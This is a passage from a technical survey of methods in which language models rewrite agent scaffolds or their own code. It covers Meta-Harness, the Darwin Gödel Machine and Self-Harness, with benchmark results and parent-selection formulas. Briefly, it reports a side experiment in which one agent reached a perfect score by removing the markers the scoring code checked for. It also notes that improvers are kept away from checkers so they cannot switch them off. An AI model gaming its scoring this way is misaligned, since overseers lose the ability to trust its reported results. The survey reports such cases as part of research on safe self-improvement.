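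The log of the Terminal-Bench run shows how the improver uses the history of earlier candidates to diagnose failures. The starting scaffold passed 64.4%. The improver's first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. Because both failures shared the prompt, the improver inferred that the agent was deleting files it still needed. It tried the bug fixes alone and got 63.3%. After three more failures, it stopped changing how the agent worked and only added information. The resulting scaffold, the best candidate of the run, lists the files, programming languages and package managers on the machine before the first model call, which saves the agent a few turns of looking around.

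With Claude Opus 4.6, the discovered scaffold passed 76.4% of the full benchmark's 89 tasks. Terminus-KIRA, the hand-built scaffold it started from, passed 74.7%, a difference of between one and two tasks. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 37.6% and 33.7%. The search and the final score used the same tasks, so these are not held-out results. Lee and colleagues defend this as standard practice on a small and expensive benchmark, and they checked the code for answers copied from particular tasks.

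The text-classification results are better evidence because they come from held-out questions. On three hard datasets, the chosen scaffold averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the method that stores lessons as separate entries, and it sent the model less than a quarter as much extra text. Most of the gain came from one dataset, where the model predicts the criminal charge from a case description and the score rose from 29% to 45%. The scaffold first lists all the possible charges, then shows one relevant example of each, followed by pairs of similar cases that led to different charges. On a chemistry dataset, it scored 2 points lower than ACE.

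A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 iterations and takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues tested only one improver. In *HERO* (2026), another group ran Meta-Harness as a baseline with GPT-5 writing the candidates, and kept the starting scaffold whenever no candidate beat it. That rule adds no overhead and avoids replacing a scaffold with one that scored worse.

### Edits that come with a prediction

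In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the improver more structure. They divided the scaffold into seven kinds of file: system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, sub-agent settings and long-term memory. Middleware is code that runs between the model's steps, for example to intercept the agent when it tries to finish. Each edit has its own entry in the version history, so the program can undo one edit without losing the others.

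The seed agent has one tool, a shell. The improver can't write to the task checker, the logs or the model settings, since otherwise it could raise the score by switching off the checker or choosing a stronger model.

In each round the agent attempts all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at least twice. Another model-based program reads the traces and writes a report on every task, plus an overview. The improver can open the raw traces to check a report. With each edit, the improver must list the tasks it expects to fix and those it might break. The next round compares these lists with the results, and the program reverts edits that didn't work.

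The improver was much better at predicting which tasks an edit would fix than which it would break. About a third of the tasks it predicted would be fixed were fixed, and its lists covered 51.4% of all the tasks that newly passed, roughly five times better than chance. But its lists of tasks at risk contained only 11.1% of the tasks that went on to fail, compared with 5.4% for random guesses. A builder therefore needs to retest after each edit and be able to roll it back, even when the improver gives a convincing explanation of why the edit should help.

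With GPT-5.4 in every role, the pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0% in the best of ten rounds of edits. OpenAI's hand-built Codex scaffold got 71.9%, and ACE, starting from the same seed, got 68.9%. The 77.0% was measured on the same tasks that guided the edits. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search never used, the new scaffold solved two more of the 500 tasks than the seed (75.6% versus 75.2%) and used 12% fewer tokens.

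Lin and colleagues also tested each evolved part alone in the seed agent. Long-term memory reached 75.3%, the tools 73.0% and the middleware 71.9%, but the evolved system prompt lowered the score to 67.4%. The separate gains add up to more than the gain from all the parts together, because several parts made the agent recheck its work. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone (63.3%) beat the complete scaffold (53.3%), which made the agent use too many of its turns on checking.

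The search took about 32 hours. Ten rounds with two attempts per task come to 1,780 agent runs, some lasting up to an hour.

### Summaries or full traces

Systems before Meta-Harness worked from compressed feedback. Lee and colleagues estimate that GEPA gets about 8,000 tokens of it per step and TextGrad about 15,000. To test whether this matters, they ran their text-classification search with three levels of access, all of which included the earlier source code and scores.

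| What else the improver saw | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The summaries did not help, and the typical candidate written with full traces beat the best one written without them. These scores come from the search tasks, with one improver and one kind of problem, so the size of the gap may not carry over. It makes sense that full traces would help, though, because a summary has to leave out details before anyone knows which one explains the failure.

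How much this matters depends on the length of the task. When a program answers a question in two or three model calls, the mistake is close to the wrong answer, and a short comment usually captures it. An agent that works in a terminal for an hour may fail because of something it deleted forty steps earlier. Full traces are only useful if the improver can navigate thousands of files, which Lee and colleagues think became practical around early 2026, when coding agents improved. Lin and colleagues' reports, with the raw traces still available, are a sensible compromise for a builder who pays for every token the improver reads. In either case it makes sense to save the complete traces, because they can't be recovered from a summary.

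Lee and colleagues add some advice from running the system:

- Use 50 to 100 search tasks that the starting scaffold finds hard, few enough to allow about 50 full evaluations.
- Tell the improver what it must produce and what it must not touch, but leave the diagnosis to it. They found that rewriting these instructions improved the search more than running it for longer.
- Run a test that takes a few seconds before each full evaluation, to catch code that doesn't load.
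- Score the candidates with a separate program, not with the improver.

### How good are models at this job?

Each of these systems comes with results chosen to show that it works. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, instead compared several improvers under the same conditions. Each improver was a coding agent that could rewrite a target agent's prompts, tools and control flow. It could evaluate its work eight times and read the traces from the training tasks, but had no access to the test tasks. The target agents all ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

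Seven improver set-ups, five benchmarks and three repeats make 105 runs, and 15 more runs used GEPA for comparison. The improvers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2-Codex. These are the average scores, in percent, for the improvers that ran on Sonnet 4.5:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | VeRO's agent, any edit | VeRO's agent, prompts and parameters only | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
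| GAIA (multi-step questions) | 7 | 26 | 11 | 21 |
| TAU-Bench Retail (customer service with tools) | 38 | 55 | 42 | 38 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 61 | 73 | 69 | 66 |
| GPQA (science) | 60 | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| MATH | 87 | 86 | 88 | 86 |
| Average | 50 | 61 | 54 | 54 |

The three tasks that depend on tools improved, but the two that depend on reasoning, GPQA and MATH, barely did. Their held-out scores stayed flat when Ursekar and colleagues varied the budget from 2 evaluations to 32. An improver can give an agent a search tool it lacked, but it can't make the base model reason better within a single call. GAIA had the most room for improvement because its starting agent had no tools. It also had no separate test set, so the same 87 tasks apparently served both to choose the best version and to report its score.

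The improvers could edit anything, but mostly edited prompts. Ursekar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the changes each improver made between evaluations. After the first round, more than half of the changes at every stage of the search were to prompts, and the variety of edits dropped sharply. Apparently the improvers tried ambitious changes, and went back to rewording prompts when those failed. This habit probably lowers their scores, since the agent that could edit only prompts and parameters averaged 7 points less than the one that could edit everything.

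The choice of model also mattered, but not consistently. In the one set-up that Ursekar and colleagues ran with all three models, Opus averaged 59%, Sonnet 57% and GPT-5.2-Codex 52%, though GPT-5.2-Codex was best on GPQA. They evaluated each version only once, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a real difference. On the tool-use tasks, they usually found the best version in the first half of the search, which suggests trying several short searches before running a long one.

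Agents that start out well built have less to gain. On GAIA, the largest improvement was 11.5 points for a minimal agent with four tools and a 25-line prompt, and 6.9 points for a more elaborate one. The minimal agent did best when the improver had detailed guidance and a collection of design patterns, while the elaborate agent did best when the improver had very little instruction.

The three models in the study are older than the Opus 4.6 behind Meta-Harness, and newer models may focus less on prompts. The study also includes a small test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, again starting from Terminus-KIRA with Claude Haiku 4.5. The starting scaffold passed 27 of 89 tasks, and three searches produced scaffolds that passed 27, 30 and 33. Two of the searches found the same bug in the code that reads the model's tool requests, which had caused 11 of the 41 crashes. The search that reached 33 never fixed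 this bug and improved its result by shortening the text sent to the model.

One complete pass over the 89 tasks cost about $180 in that test. At that price, ten rounds with two attempts per task, the minimum in Lin and colleagues' design, would cost about $3,600, excluding the improver. Cutting repeats to save money is risky because scores for the same scaffold and model can differ between measurements. Terminus-KIRA with Haiku passed 30.3% of tasks in Ursekar and colleagues' baseline and 33.7% on the public leaderboard, the figure that Lee and colleagues used. That 3.4-point gap is nearly as large as Meta-Harness's 3.9-point gain over Terminus-KIRA.

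## Letting a coding agent rewrite its own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues, the agent does most of the improver's job. Each version rewrites its own Python files to produce the next, so a better tool can help it with both the benchmark and later self-edits.

According to Ren and colleagues, an earlier system, Gödel Agent, changed its own code while running. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds an archive of past versions. Its developers also tested it with one part switched off at a time, which gives some idea of how much the self-editing contributes.

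### Why a coding agent

For a coding agent, changing its own scaffold is an ordinary programming job, so getting better at programming can also make it better at editing itself. An agent that gets better at translating contracts gains no such advantage, because it is no better at editing Python. In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, a command-line option switches `coding_agent.py` from working on someone else's project, such as Django, to working on a copy of the agent's own folder.

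Zhang and colleagues state that the design relies on the assumption that coding benchmarks are a good measure of how well an agent can edit itself. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a plain-language account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's group at the University of British Columbia, goes further and equates benchmark performance with self-editing ability.

Solving benchmark tasks and improving an agent's own code are only partly the same skill. A benchmark task starts from a report of a specific fault, and hidden tests check whether the agent fixed it. A change to the agent has no such tests, and its value depends on how the agent then performs on dozens of other tasks. The hard part is often deciding what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, OpenAI's o1 chooses the changes. A better coding agent may make them more reliably, but o1 gets no better at choosing them during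 the run.

### From a failed task to a new agent

The search program first tests the seed agent and puts it in the archive. Each iteration then goes like this:

1. The program draws parents from the archive, two at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot.
2. For each parent, o1 reads the agent's code and the record of a task that the agent failed. The record contains the bug report, the log of the attempt, the agent's code change, the official tests and their results.
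3. o1 lists possible improvements, picks one and writes it up as a feature request, in the style that programmers use on the code-sharing site GitHub.
4. The parent receives the request as a task and edits a copy of its own folder.
5. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
6. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, however low. If it can't, the program discards it.

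The third step makes self-improvement the same kind of problem as those in SWE-bench, whose tasks are also GitHub requests. For example, o1 requested the string-replacement command, and an agent then added it to its editor and wrote a file of five tests for it. The tests covered a successful replacement, a missing passage, a repeated passage, a call with missing inputs and a path that doesn't exist.

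The last step is lenient about low scores because an agent that works but scores badly can still produce a better one. An agent that can't edit code can neither solve tasks nor produce a successor.

In o1's prompt, Zhang and colleagues ask for improvements that would work on any project rather than one codebase. They also warn against endless loops and against forcing the agent to use a particular tool at set times. For Polyglot they added a note on the exact format of tool descriptions, including the level at which certain words must appear. This note is so specific that they probably wrote it after watching agents break their own code.

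The prompt also gives o1 the official tests, which the agent never sees during a task, so the answers could in theory end up in the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this. The tests still influence which edits o1 asks for, so a task used for diagnosis can't also be used as a held-out task.

The published prompt shows o1 one agent and one failure, and nothing about the rest of the archive, whereas the improver in Meta-Harness can read the full history. Leaving out the archive keeps the prompt short, but o1 can then request something that another branch of the search has already tried. Such repetition sometimes helps, because a second attempt at the same idea can turn out much better.

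On SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both attempted the tasks and wrote the self-edits. On Polyglot, the agents used o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, for the tasks to save time and money, but still used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the self-edits. Benchmark scores are less closely tied to self-editing skill on Polyglot, because a scaffold that helps o3-mini may do little for Claude.

### Tests on 10, 60 and 200 tasks

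Testing every agent on hundreds of tasks would be expensive, so the SWE-bench tests come in three rounds:

| Round | Tasks | Agents that take it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 10, all from Django | Every new agent |
| Estimate | 50 more, half from Django and half from Sphinx | Agents that can still edit code |
| Closer estimate | 140 more, 118 from Django and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy | Agents that solve over 40% of the first 60 and rank in the archive's top two |

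The 40% threshold is a rule of thumb that Zhang and colleagues based on the noise in their first runs. The testing sequence for Polyglot is shorter. An agent starts with 10 tasks that cover all six programming languages, and if it solves more than 40% of them, it goes on to a set of 50.

Staged testing reserves most of the budget for promising agents, but it means that agents in the same archive can have scores from different sets of tasks. A comparison between an agent tested on 60 tasks and one tested on 200 is therefore only approximate. The longer test also doesn't add much variety, since 153 of the 200 tasks come from Django.

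### Choosing the next parent

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working agents it has already produced. For agent i, let αᵢ be the share of tasks it solved and nᵢ the number of its children that can still edit code. The program computes

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (αᵢ − 0.5)))

hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

and gives the agent the probability

pᵢ = sᵢhᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ

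The first formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Its midpoint is at a score of 0.5, and the factor of 10 sets its steepness. The second formula gives a bonus to agents that the search has not explored much. The draw excludes agents with a perfect score because they cannot score any higher.

Take an archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | s | h | s × h | Chance |
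|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |

C has the best score, so a greedy search would always pick it. Without the bonus for unexplored agents, C would have a 61% chance of being drawn. But C already has four working children and B has none, so the bonus makes B more likely to be drawn.

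Suppose the program picks B, and B produces a working agent D that scores 0.45. B's weight halves to 0.134, and D enters with a weight of 0.378. The chances of being picked next are now about 7% for A, 20% for B, 15% for C and 57% for D. The search is likely to continue with D, the newest branch, even though C still has the highest score.

Only working children lower an agent's selection weight, so an agent whose edits repeatedly produce broken children retains its full weight, and the search can keep returning to it. This makes sense if the failures are bad luck, but if the agent's design makes it prone to breaking itself, the search wastes its budget, and a builder may prefer to count every attempt.

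The sigmoid also needs adjusting to the benchmark. Up to the midpoint, scoring ten percentage points higher multiplies an agent's weight by about 1.9 to 2.7. Near the top of the scale the curve is almost flat. An agent that scores 0.95 has a weight of 0.989 and one that scores 0.85 has a weight of 0.971, so the difference in score would barely affect which one is drawn. The midpoint should be higher if the base model is strong or the tasks are easy.

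AFlow splits a fifth of the selection probability equally among its candidates, but the Darwin Gödel Machine does not. There, an agent that scores 0.20 and has four working children has a weight of about 0.009, roughly a fiftieth of the weight of a new agent that scores 0.50. Its chance of being selected never reaches zero, so in principle the search can always go back to the beginning.

### Scores after 80 iterations

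After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from the seed agent's 20.0%. On Polyglot the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues then ran both agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the seed scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%.

The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 search tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The seed agent did about equally well on both sets, so the search tasks were not easier for it. The best agent's lower score on the full benchmark would be expected if part of its gain came from luck or from fitting the search tasks. The 30.7% is not strictly a held-out score, because the full benchmark includes those tasks. There is no matching figure for SWE-bench, where the 50.0% comes from the tasks that guided the search.

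Zhang and colleagues compared the results with scaffolds that people had written by hand. The best open-source entry that the organisers of SWE-bench Verified had checked by April 2025 was OpenHands, which also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks, about the same as the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent clearly beat Aider, a popular coding assistant whose developers had tested it against that benchmark for over a year.

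The seed agent's low score matters as much as the final agent's score. When Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it reported 49% on SWE-bench Verified using a scaffold with a simple prompt, a shell and an editing tool. The Darwin Gödel Machine's seed agent has the same model and the same kind of scaffold, but it scored 20.0%. Although the task sets differ, that probably explains little of the gap, since OpenHands scored 53.0% on all 500 tasks and 51.0% on the subset of 200.

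One obvious difference is that Anthropic's editor already had string replacement, which the seed's editor lacked. The shells look much alike, and both come with notes for the model about escaping special characters, the lack of internet access and running long commands in the background. A large part of the 30-point gain therefore came from making up for a handicap in the seed. The search did this without anyone pointing out the handicap, but the result gives little evidence about whether the method can improve a scaffold that is already good.

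### The edits behind the best agent

Zhang and colleagues list six edits that lead from the seed agent to the best SWE-bench agent:

- **Retries.** The agent checks its code change before it finishes. If the change is empty or touches only test files, the agent starts again from a clean copy, up to three attempts in all.
- **Line ranges.** The editor can show, for example, lines 200 to 260 of a file instead of the whole file.
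- **String replacement.** A command that swaps one exact passage takes the place of the command that overwrote the whole file.
- **Summaries.** When a conversation becomes too long for the base model, the agent condenses the older messages and carries on. The seed agent stopped with an error.
- **Several candidates.** The agent aims for three valid code changes, runs the project's existing tests on each, and asks a model to pick the best.
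- **Learning from earlier attempts.** Each new attempt starts with the previous code changes, their test scores and the test reports in its prompt. The agent then submits the change with the highest test score and asks a model only to break ties.

Agents wrote tests for several of these edits. The test file for the retry check is 77 lines long and covers an empty change, a change to tests only, a change to source code, a change to both and a deleted file.

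The agent that introduced string replacement scored 40.5%. The list appears to be in the order the edits were made. If so, the first three edits account for about 20 of the 30 points, and the last three add 9.5. Line ranges and string replacement improve each attempt, but the two edits that deal with several candidates make the agent do up to three times as much work on a task. This is test-time scaling, and a developer could get it by running the unedited agent three times and choosing among the results.

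### One idea, two implementations

Two branches of the search tried to give the editor finer control. The agent with string replacement scored 40.5%, while the other scored 23.3%, barely above the seed. These percentages match 81 of 200 tasks and 14 of 60, so the scores probably come from different test rounds, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

The weaker version kept the old overwrite command and added two modes to it. In line mode, the model gives a line number and an action, such as inserting or deleting. In token mode, the model gives an old piece of text and a new one. A final check rejects the edit if the file looks too different before and after.

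The code suggests several reasons why this did worse, although nobody tested them one at a time:

- Line mode relies on the model to get line numbers right, and the numbers shift after every insertion or deletion.
- Token mode replaces every occurrence of the old text. A request to change one variable called `count` would also alter every other `count` in the file, including the middle of `account`.
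- The final check rejects an edit that changes the first or last three lines of a file too much. Adding a few imports at the top of a file, which is a routine part of fixing a bug, can fail for that reason.
- The model has to choose among three modes and fill in a nested list of actions, which gives it more ways to make a mistake.

All of this code works as written and passes the examples in its own test file. Its faults appear only when a model uses the tool on real projects. A language model that only read the two versions could easily prefer the more elaborate one, so a builder has good reason to run both.

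Anthropic's engineers had reached the same conclusion by hand, after trying several ways of specifying edits and finding string replacement the most reliable. The research organisation Epoch AI describes how it runs the benchmark in *SWE-bench Verified*, which lists a shell and an Anthropic-style text editor among Epoch AI's standard tools. The search arrived at a design that people who build coding agents had already settled on. This shows that the scores guide the search in a sensible direction, but it is weaker evidence that the method can discover something new.

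### Small faults in a winning agent

On Polyglot, four successive edits led to the best agent. The first lets the agent attempt a task up to three times, running tests after each attempt and reading a report of the results before the next. The second adds line ranges, string replacement, insertion at a line and an undo command to the editor. The third changes how insertion works, and the fourth makes the test report much more detailed.

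This code has a flaw that an overall score may not reveal. The report in the first edit counts passed tests by looking for "ok" in the output and failed tests by looking for "not ok", so it counts every "not ok" as both a pass and a failure. The fourth edit added proper parsing for Python, JavaScript and Rust but kept the old count as a fallback, so C++, Go and Java still depend on it.

The other fault came from a correction. The original command put new text before the line the model named. After the third edit, the command puts it after that line but still rejects any line number below 1, so the agent can no longer use it to insert anything above the first line of a file.

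Neither fault did enough damage to stop the agent from winning, because the model can use string replacement to add a line at the top and can read the test output itself. But later agents inherit such faults, which accumulate. A developer who wants to use an evolved scaffold should review its code like any other contribution and expect to find mistakes that a careful programmer would have caught.

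### Steps that lowered the score

On the path to the best SWE-bench agent, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to outscore all earlier agents. Sakana AI reports that some of the weaker ancestors were instrumental in finding the features behind later breakthroughs.

When a score drops after an edit, the edit may have been a useful first step that needed a second edit to bring a gain, which is the explanation the researchers favour. Or the new agent may be no worse than its parent and have scored lower by chance. An agent that solves 30% of tasks on average will often score six percentage points higher or lower on a sample of 60. An archive helps in both cases, because one bad score doesn't end a branch. But the drops alone don't show how often the search had to go through a worse agent to reach a better one.

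### Removing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the system. The Polyglot figures are for the 50-task set.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always edit the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed improver: the seed agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always edit the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
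| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version without an archive barely improved, because it had no earlier version to return to after a bad edit. The greedy version could return to the best agent so far, and that alone added 16.7 points on SWE-bench. Choosing parents from the whole archive added another 10.3. For a builder on a small budget, keeping the best version comes before choosing parents more carefully.

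One version tests the effect of self-reference by keeping the improver fixed. The archive and the method of choosing parents stay the same, but the seed agent writes every edit, much as a fixed meta-agent does in Meta Agent Search. The score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, so more than half of the total gain did not depend on the improver getting better. This version improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving.

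Self-editing added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. Improvements may have built on each other, so that each generation was a better improver than the last. Alternatively, the seed agent may have been a poor improver because of its crude editor, and one repair, the string-replacement command, may have fixed most of the problem. A control with a fixed improver that had a good editor from the start would separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not include one.

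The number of working agents is consistent with either reading. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% with the fixed improver. The full system had about one and a half times as many working versions to choose from, and the best of a larger group tends to score higher even if the ideas behind the edits are no better. But the version without an archive also produced only 32.5% working agents, although its agents did edit themselves, so self-editing makes the improver more reliable only if the search keeps good versions to edit from.

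The size of these gaps is somewhat uncertain because the SWE-bench figures seem to come from a single run of each version, and because the full system's run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the runs without an archive or with a fixed improver.

### The parts that stayed fixed

The agent could rewrite its prompts, tools, control logic and memory handling, which make up the whole scaffold as Ren and colleagues define it. Several other parts of the system stayed the same for all 80 iterations.

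Every agent in the SWE-bench run called the same base model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights did not change. The best agent also outscored the seed when the researchers swapped in other models. Zhang and colleagues expect the base model to limit what their system can achieve, and suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script and so update the model too. Testing each of those edits would take far more compute, because it would mean training a model.

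The diagnosis did not change either, since o1 worked with the same prompt throughout and the agent could not edit it.

The benchmark tasks and the scoring were also outside the agent's reach, which is necessary for the scores to be meaningful. This separation is hard to arrange. In a side experiment on faked tool use, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code looked for, which the agent's own code wrote. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit and restricted network access. Zhang and colleagues warn that the released code runs untrusted programs written by a model, which may be destructive even without bad intent.

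An agent's scaffold changed only between tests, not while the agent worked on a benchmark task. Live-SWE-agent, which Ren and colleagues describe as a later system in the same line, changes its tools during a task. It can build a tool for the problem it is working on, but it has no set of test scores to show whether the tool helps in general.

Finally, the agent could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Both belong to a separate program, `DGM_outer.py`, which starts the agents and records their scores. A coding agent could in principle edit this program, since it is written in Python, but Zhang and colleagues left that out for lack of computing budget. Testing a new tool takes one round of tests on one agent, while testing a new rule for choosing parents would require running a whole search under that rule and comparing the result with a search under the old one.

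## Deciding which self-edits to keep

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing which agent to edit next led to a SWE-bench score 10.3 points higher than always editing the top-scoring agent, but one run cost about $22,000. Other researchers have tried simpler rules and stricter ones, and one group uses no task scores.

Scores are noisy, so a lenient rule for keeping edits accepts some that only looked good by luck, while a strict rule discards some that would have helped later.

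### Building on the best version so far

The simplest rule is to let the highest-scoring version write the next one. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) used this rule in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* for SICA, an agent that edits its own Python codebase. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best agent so far becomes the improver after each round of benchmark tests. One of its sub-agents, a separate model conversation with its own instructions, reads the archive of earlier versions and proposes a change. A second sub-agent writes the code, and a further step verifies it.

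SICA's diagnosis step is part of the agent's own code, so a self-edit can improve it, unlike the diagnosis o1 does in the Darwin Gödel Machine. SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, and it also improved on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. The loop uses benchmark scores to choose which agent makes the next edit, so the 53% was probably measured on the tasks used for selection and not on held-out ones.

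Keeping a child only if it outscores the current agent is easy to implement and needs no formula for choosing parents, but a lucky score can stall the search. Suppose an agent that solves 50% of tasks on average happens to solve 30 of 50 in its test, and its child solves 55% on average. The child must solve at least 31 to replace the agent, which will happen only about one time in five. The search then uses up its budget trying to beat a score that the old agent probably wouldn't repeat.

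When a search keeps a self-edit because of a lucky score, it typically goes a long time without finding a new best version, and the old one scores lower when someone retests it. Retesting the current best alongside each challenger fixes this but roughly doubles the amount of testing. It doesn't help with branches that the search never explores, and missing those branches is probably why the greedy variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine fell behind.

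### Judging an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wang, Piękos and colleagues argue that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it can improve itself. For example, an agent that drafts three solutions to every task may score well without being better at rewriting its code. They propose judging an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

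The program pools the test results of the agent and its descendants and computes

clade success rate = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

A clade with few results could have almost any true success rate. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, the search represents this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1 that narrows as results accumulate. In the simplest form, a clade with S successes and F failures gets the curve Beta(1 + S, 1 + F). The search draws one random value from each agent's curve and edits the agent with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling.

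Take three agents:

| Agent | Its own tests | Its descendants' tests | Clade total | Chance of the next edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 45 of 120 | under 1% |
| B | 24 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 60 of 120 | about 34% |
| C | 3 of 5 | none yet | 3 of 5 | about 65% |

A did better than B in its own tests, but A's descendants got worse and B's got better, so the search almost never picks A. C leads because it has only five results, which leaves its curve wide enough to produce high draws. If C's children then do badly, its curve narrows around a lower value and B takes the lead. The program can therefore start editing a new agent after a handful of tasks and save the longer tests for branches that look promising.

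Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true value of every clade could reproduce the behaviour of Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, which accepts only provably useful changes. A real search can only estimate those values from a few descendants, so the proof explains the choice of measure but doesn't guarantee good results.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper reports higher scores than earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, using fewer CPU hours. "Human-level" in its subtitle refers to the level of agents that people designed. The paper's agent, developed with GPT-5 mini and then run on GPT-5, matched the best officially checked results of such agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench.

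Ren and colleagues later ran both methods three times each from the same seed agent on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved an average of 88.3% of the tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%, a gap of one task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine took 15.7 hours and cost $30, while the Darwin Gödel Machine took 43.2 hours and cost $45.

The two searches used nearly the same number of task runs, 800 and 810. Multiplying the published rate of edits by the running time gives about 59 edits for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 25 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the newer method used about 14 task runs per edit instead of 32. Five of the people who ran this comparison had also worked on the Huxley-Gödel Machine. With Qwen-3.7-Plus and a single run of each method, the archive method solved one more task. On this evidence, judging agents by their descendants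 speeds up the search but doesn't clearly produce a better final agent.

The clade rate averages over an agent and its descendants, so an agent with one excellent child and nine poor ones gets a low rate. At the start, when no agent has descendants, the rate is just the agent's own score. A builder can compare the rates of the main branches as the run continues. If they stay within a few points of each other, the program is choosing among them almost at random.

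### Small edits and a regression test

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines accept an edit first and deal with any problems it causes later. Software teams usually do regression testing before they accept a change, which means rerunning the tests that used to pass. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) applies this practice to an agent's scaffold. The same model attempts the tasks and writes the edits, without help from a stronger model.

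Each round starts with the program grouping the agent's failures. It labels each failure with what the checker rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed and the general pattern behind that behaviour, and groups only failures that match on all three labels. This separates failures that call for different edits, such as a timeout caused by downloading a huge file and one caused by repeating a broken command.

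The model then receives the groups, a record of behaviour worth preserving and a summary of earlier attempts. It writes several small edits, each aimed at one group, and can change only the agent's configuration file. Lee and colleagues found that summaries of traces did not help the improver in Meta-Harness, but here the labelled groups were evidently enough to produce useful edits. Nobody has directly compared the two kinds of feedback.

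The program tests every candidate on two sets of tasks, with two attempts at each task. The model can read about its failures on the first set, but it never sees the second. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the program accepts the candidate only if

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0

The program rejects a candidate edit that gains ten passes on one set but loses one on the other. It merges all accepted edits into the next version.

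These are the pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, for a subset of 64 tasks that excludes those with unreliable web resources or image input:

| Base model | Tasks whose failures the model could read | Tasks used only for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% |

The edits were mostly simple. In one failed run, the Qwen agent wrote the script the task required, failed several times to fix it, then deleted it. Its new scaffold responds to a tool error with a reminder to create the missing file immediately. The MiniMax agent now creates a first version of the required output early, and after 50 tool messages it gets a note to stop repeating the same approach.

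All nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks improved on both sets of tasks, though the smallest gain was a single extra pass. The largest was GLM-5's rise from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld. Its scaffold gained a rule to read every page of records before changing anything, which is generally good advice, and a rule to return no text answer when a task only asks for an action. The second rule is partly a convention of the benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other work.

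The paper calls the second set "held-out" but uses that set's scores to decide which edits to keep, so the figures in the right-hand column are somewhat inflated. The set is also small. The percentages are consistent with 21 tasks and two attempts at each, so the three gains would be 9, 6 and 6 passes out of 42.

The acceptance rule has no margin for noise. A useless edit has a slightly better than even chance of matching or raising the score on each of the two sets, so more than a quarter of useless edits would pass. With four useless candidates in a round, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. Each accepted edit adds instructions that the model must read on every later task.

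Merging creates another risk, because two edits that help separately can interfere with each other. In the published algorithm, the merged version becomes the new baseline without having to beat the old one. A drop in the baseline's performance from one round to the next is a sign of this problem, which a builder can avoid by testing the merged version the same way as its parts.

### An edit budget, a critic and a pruner

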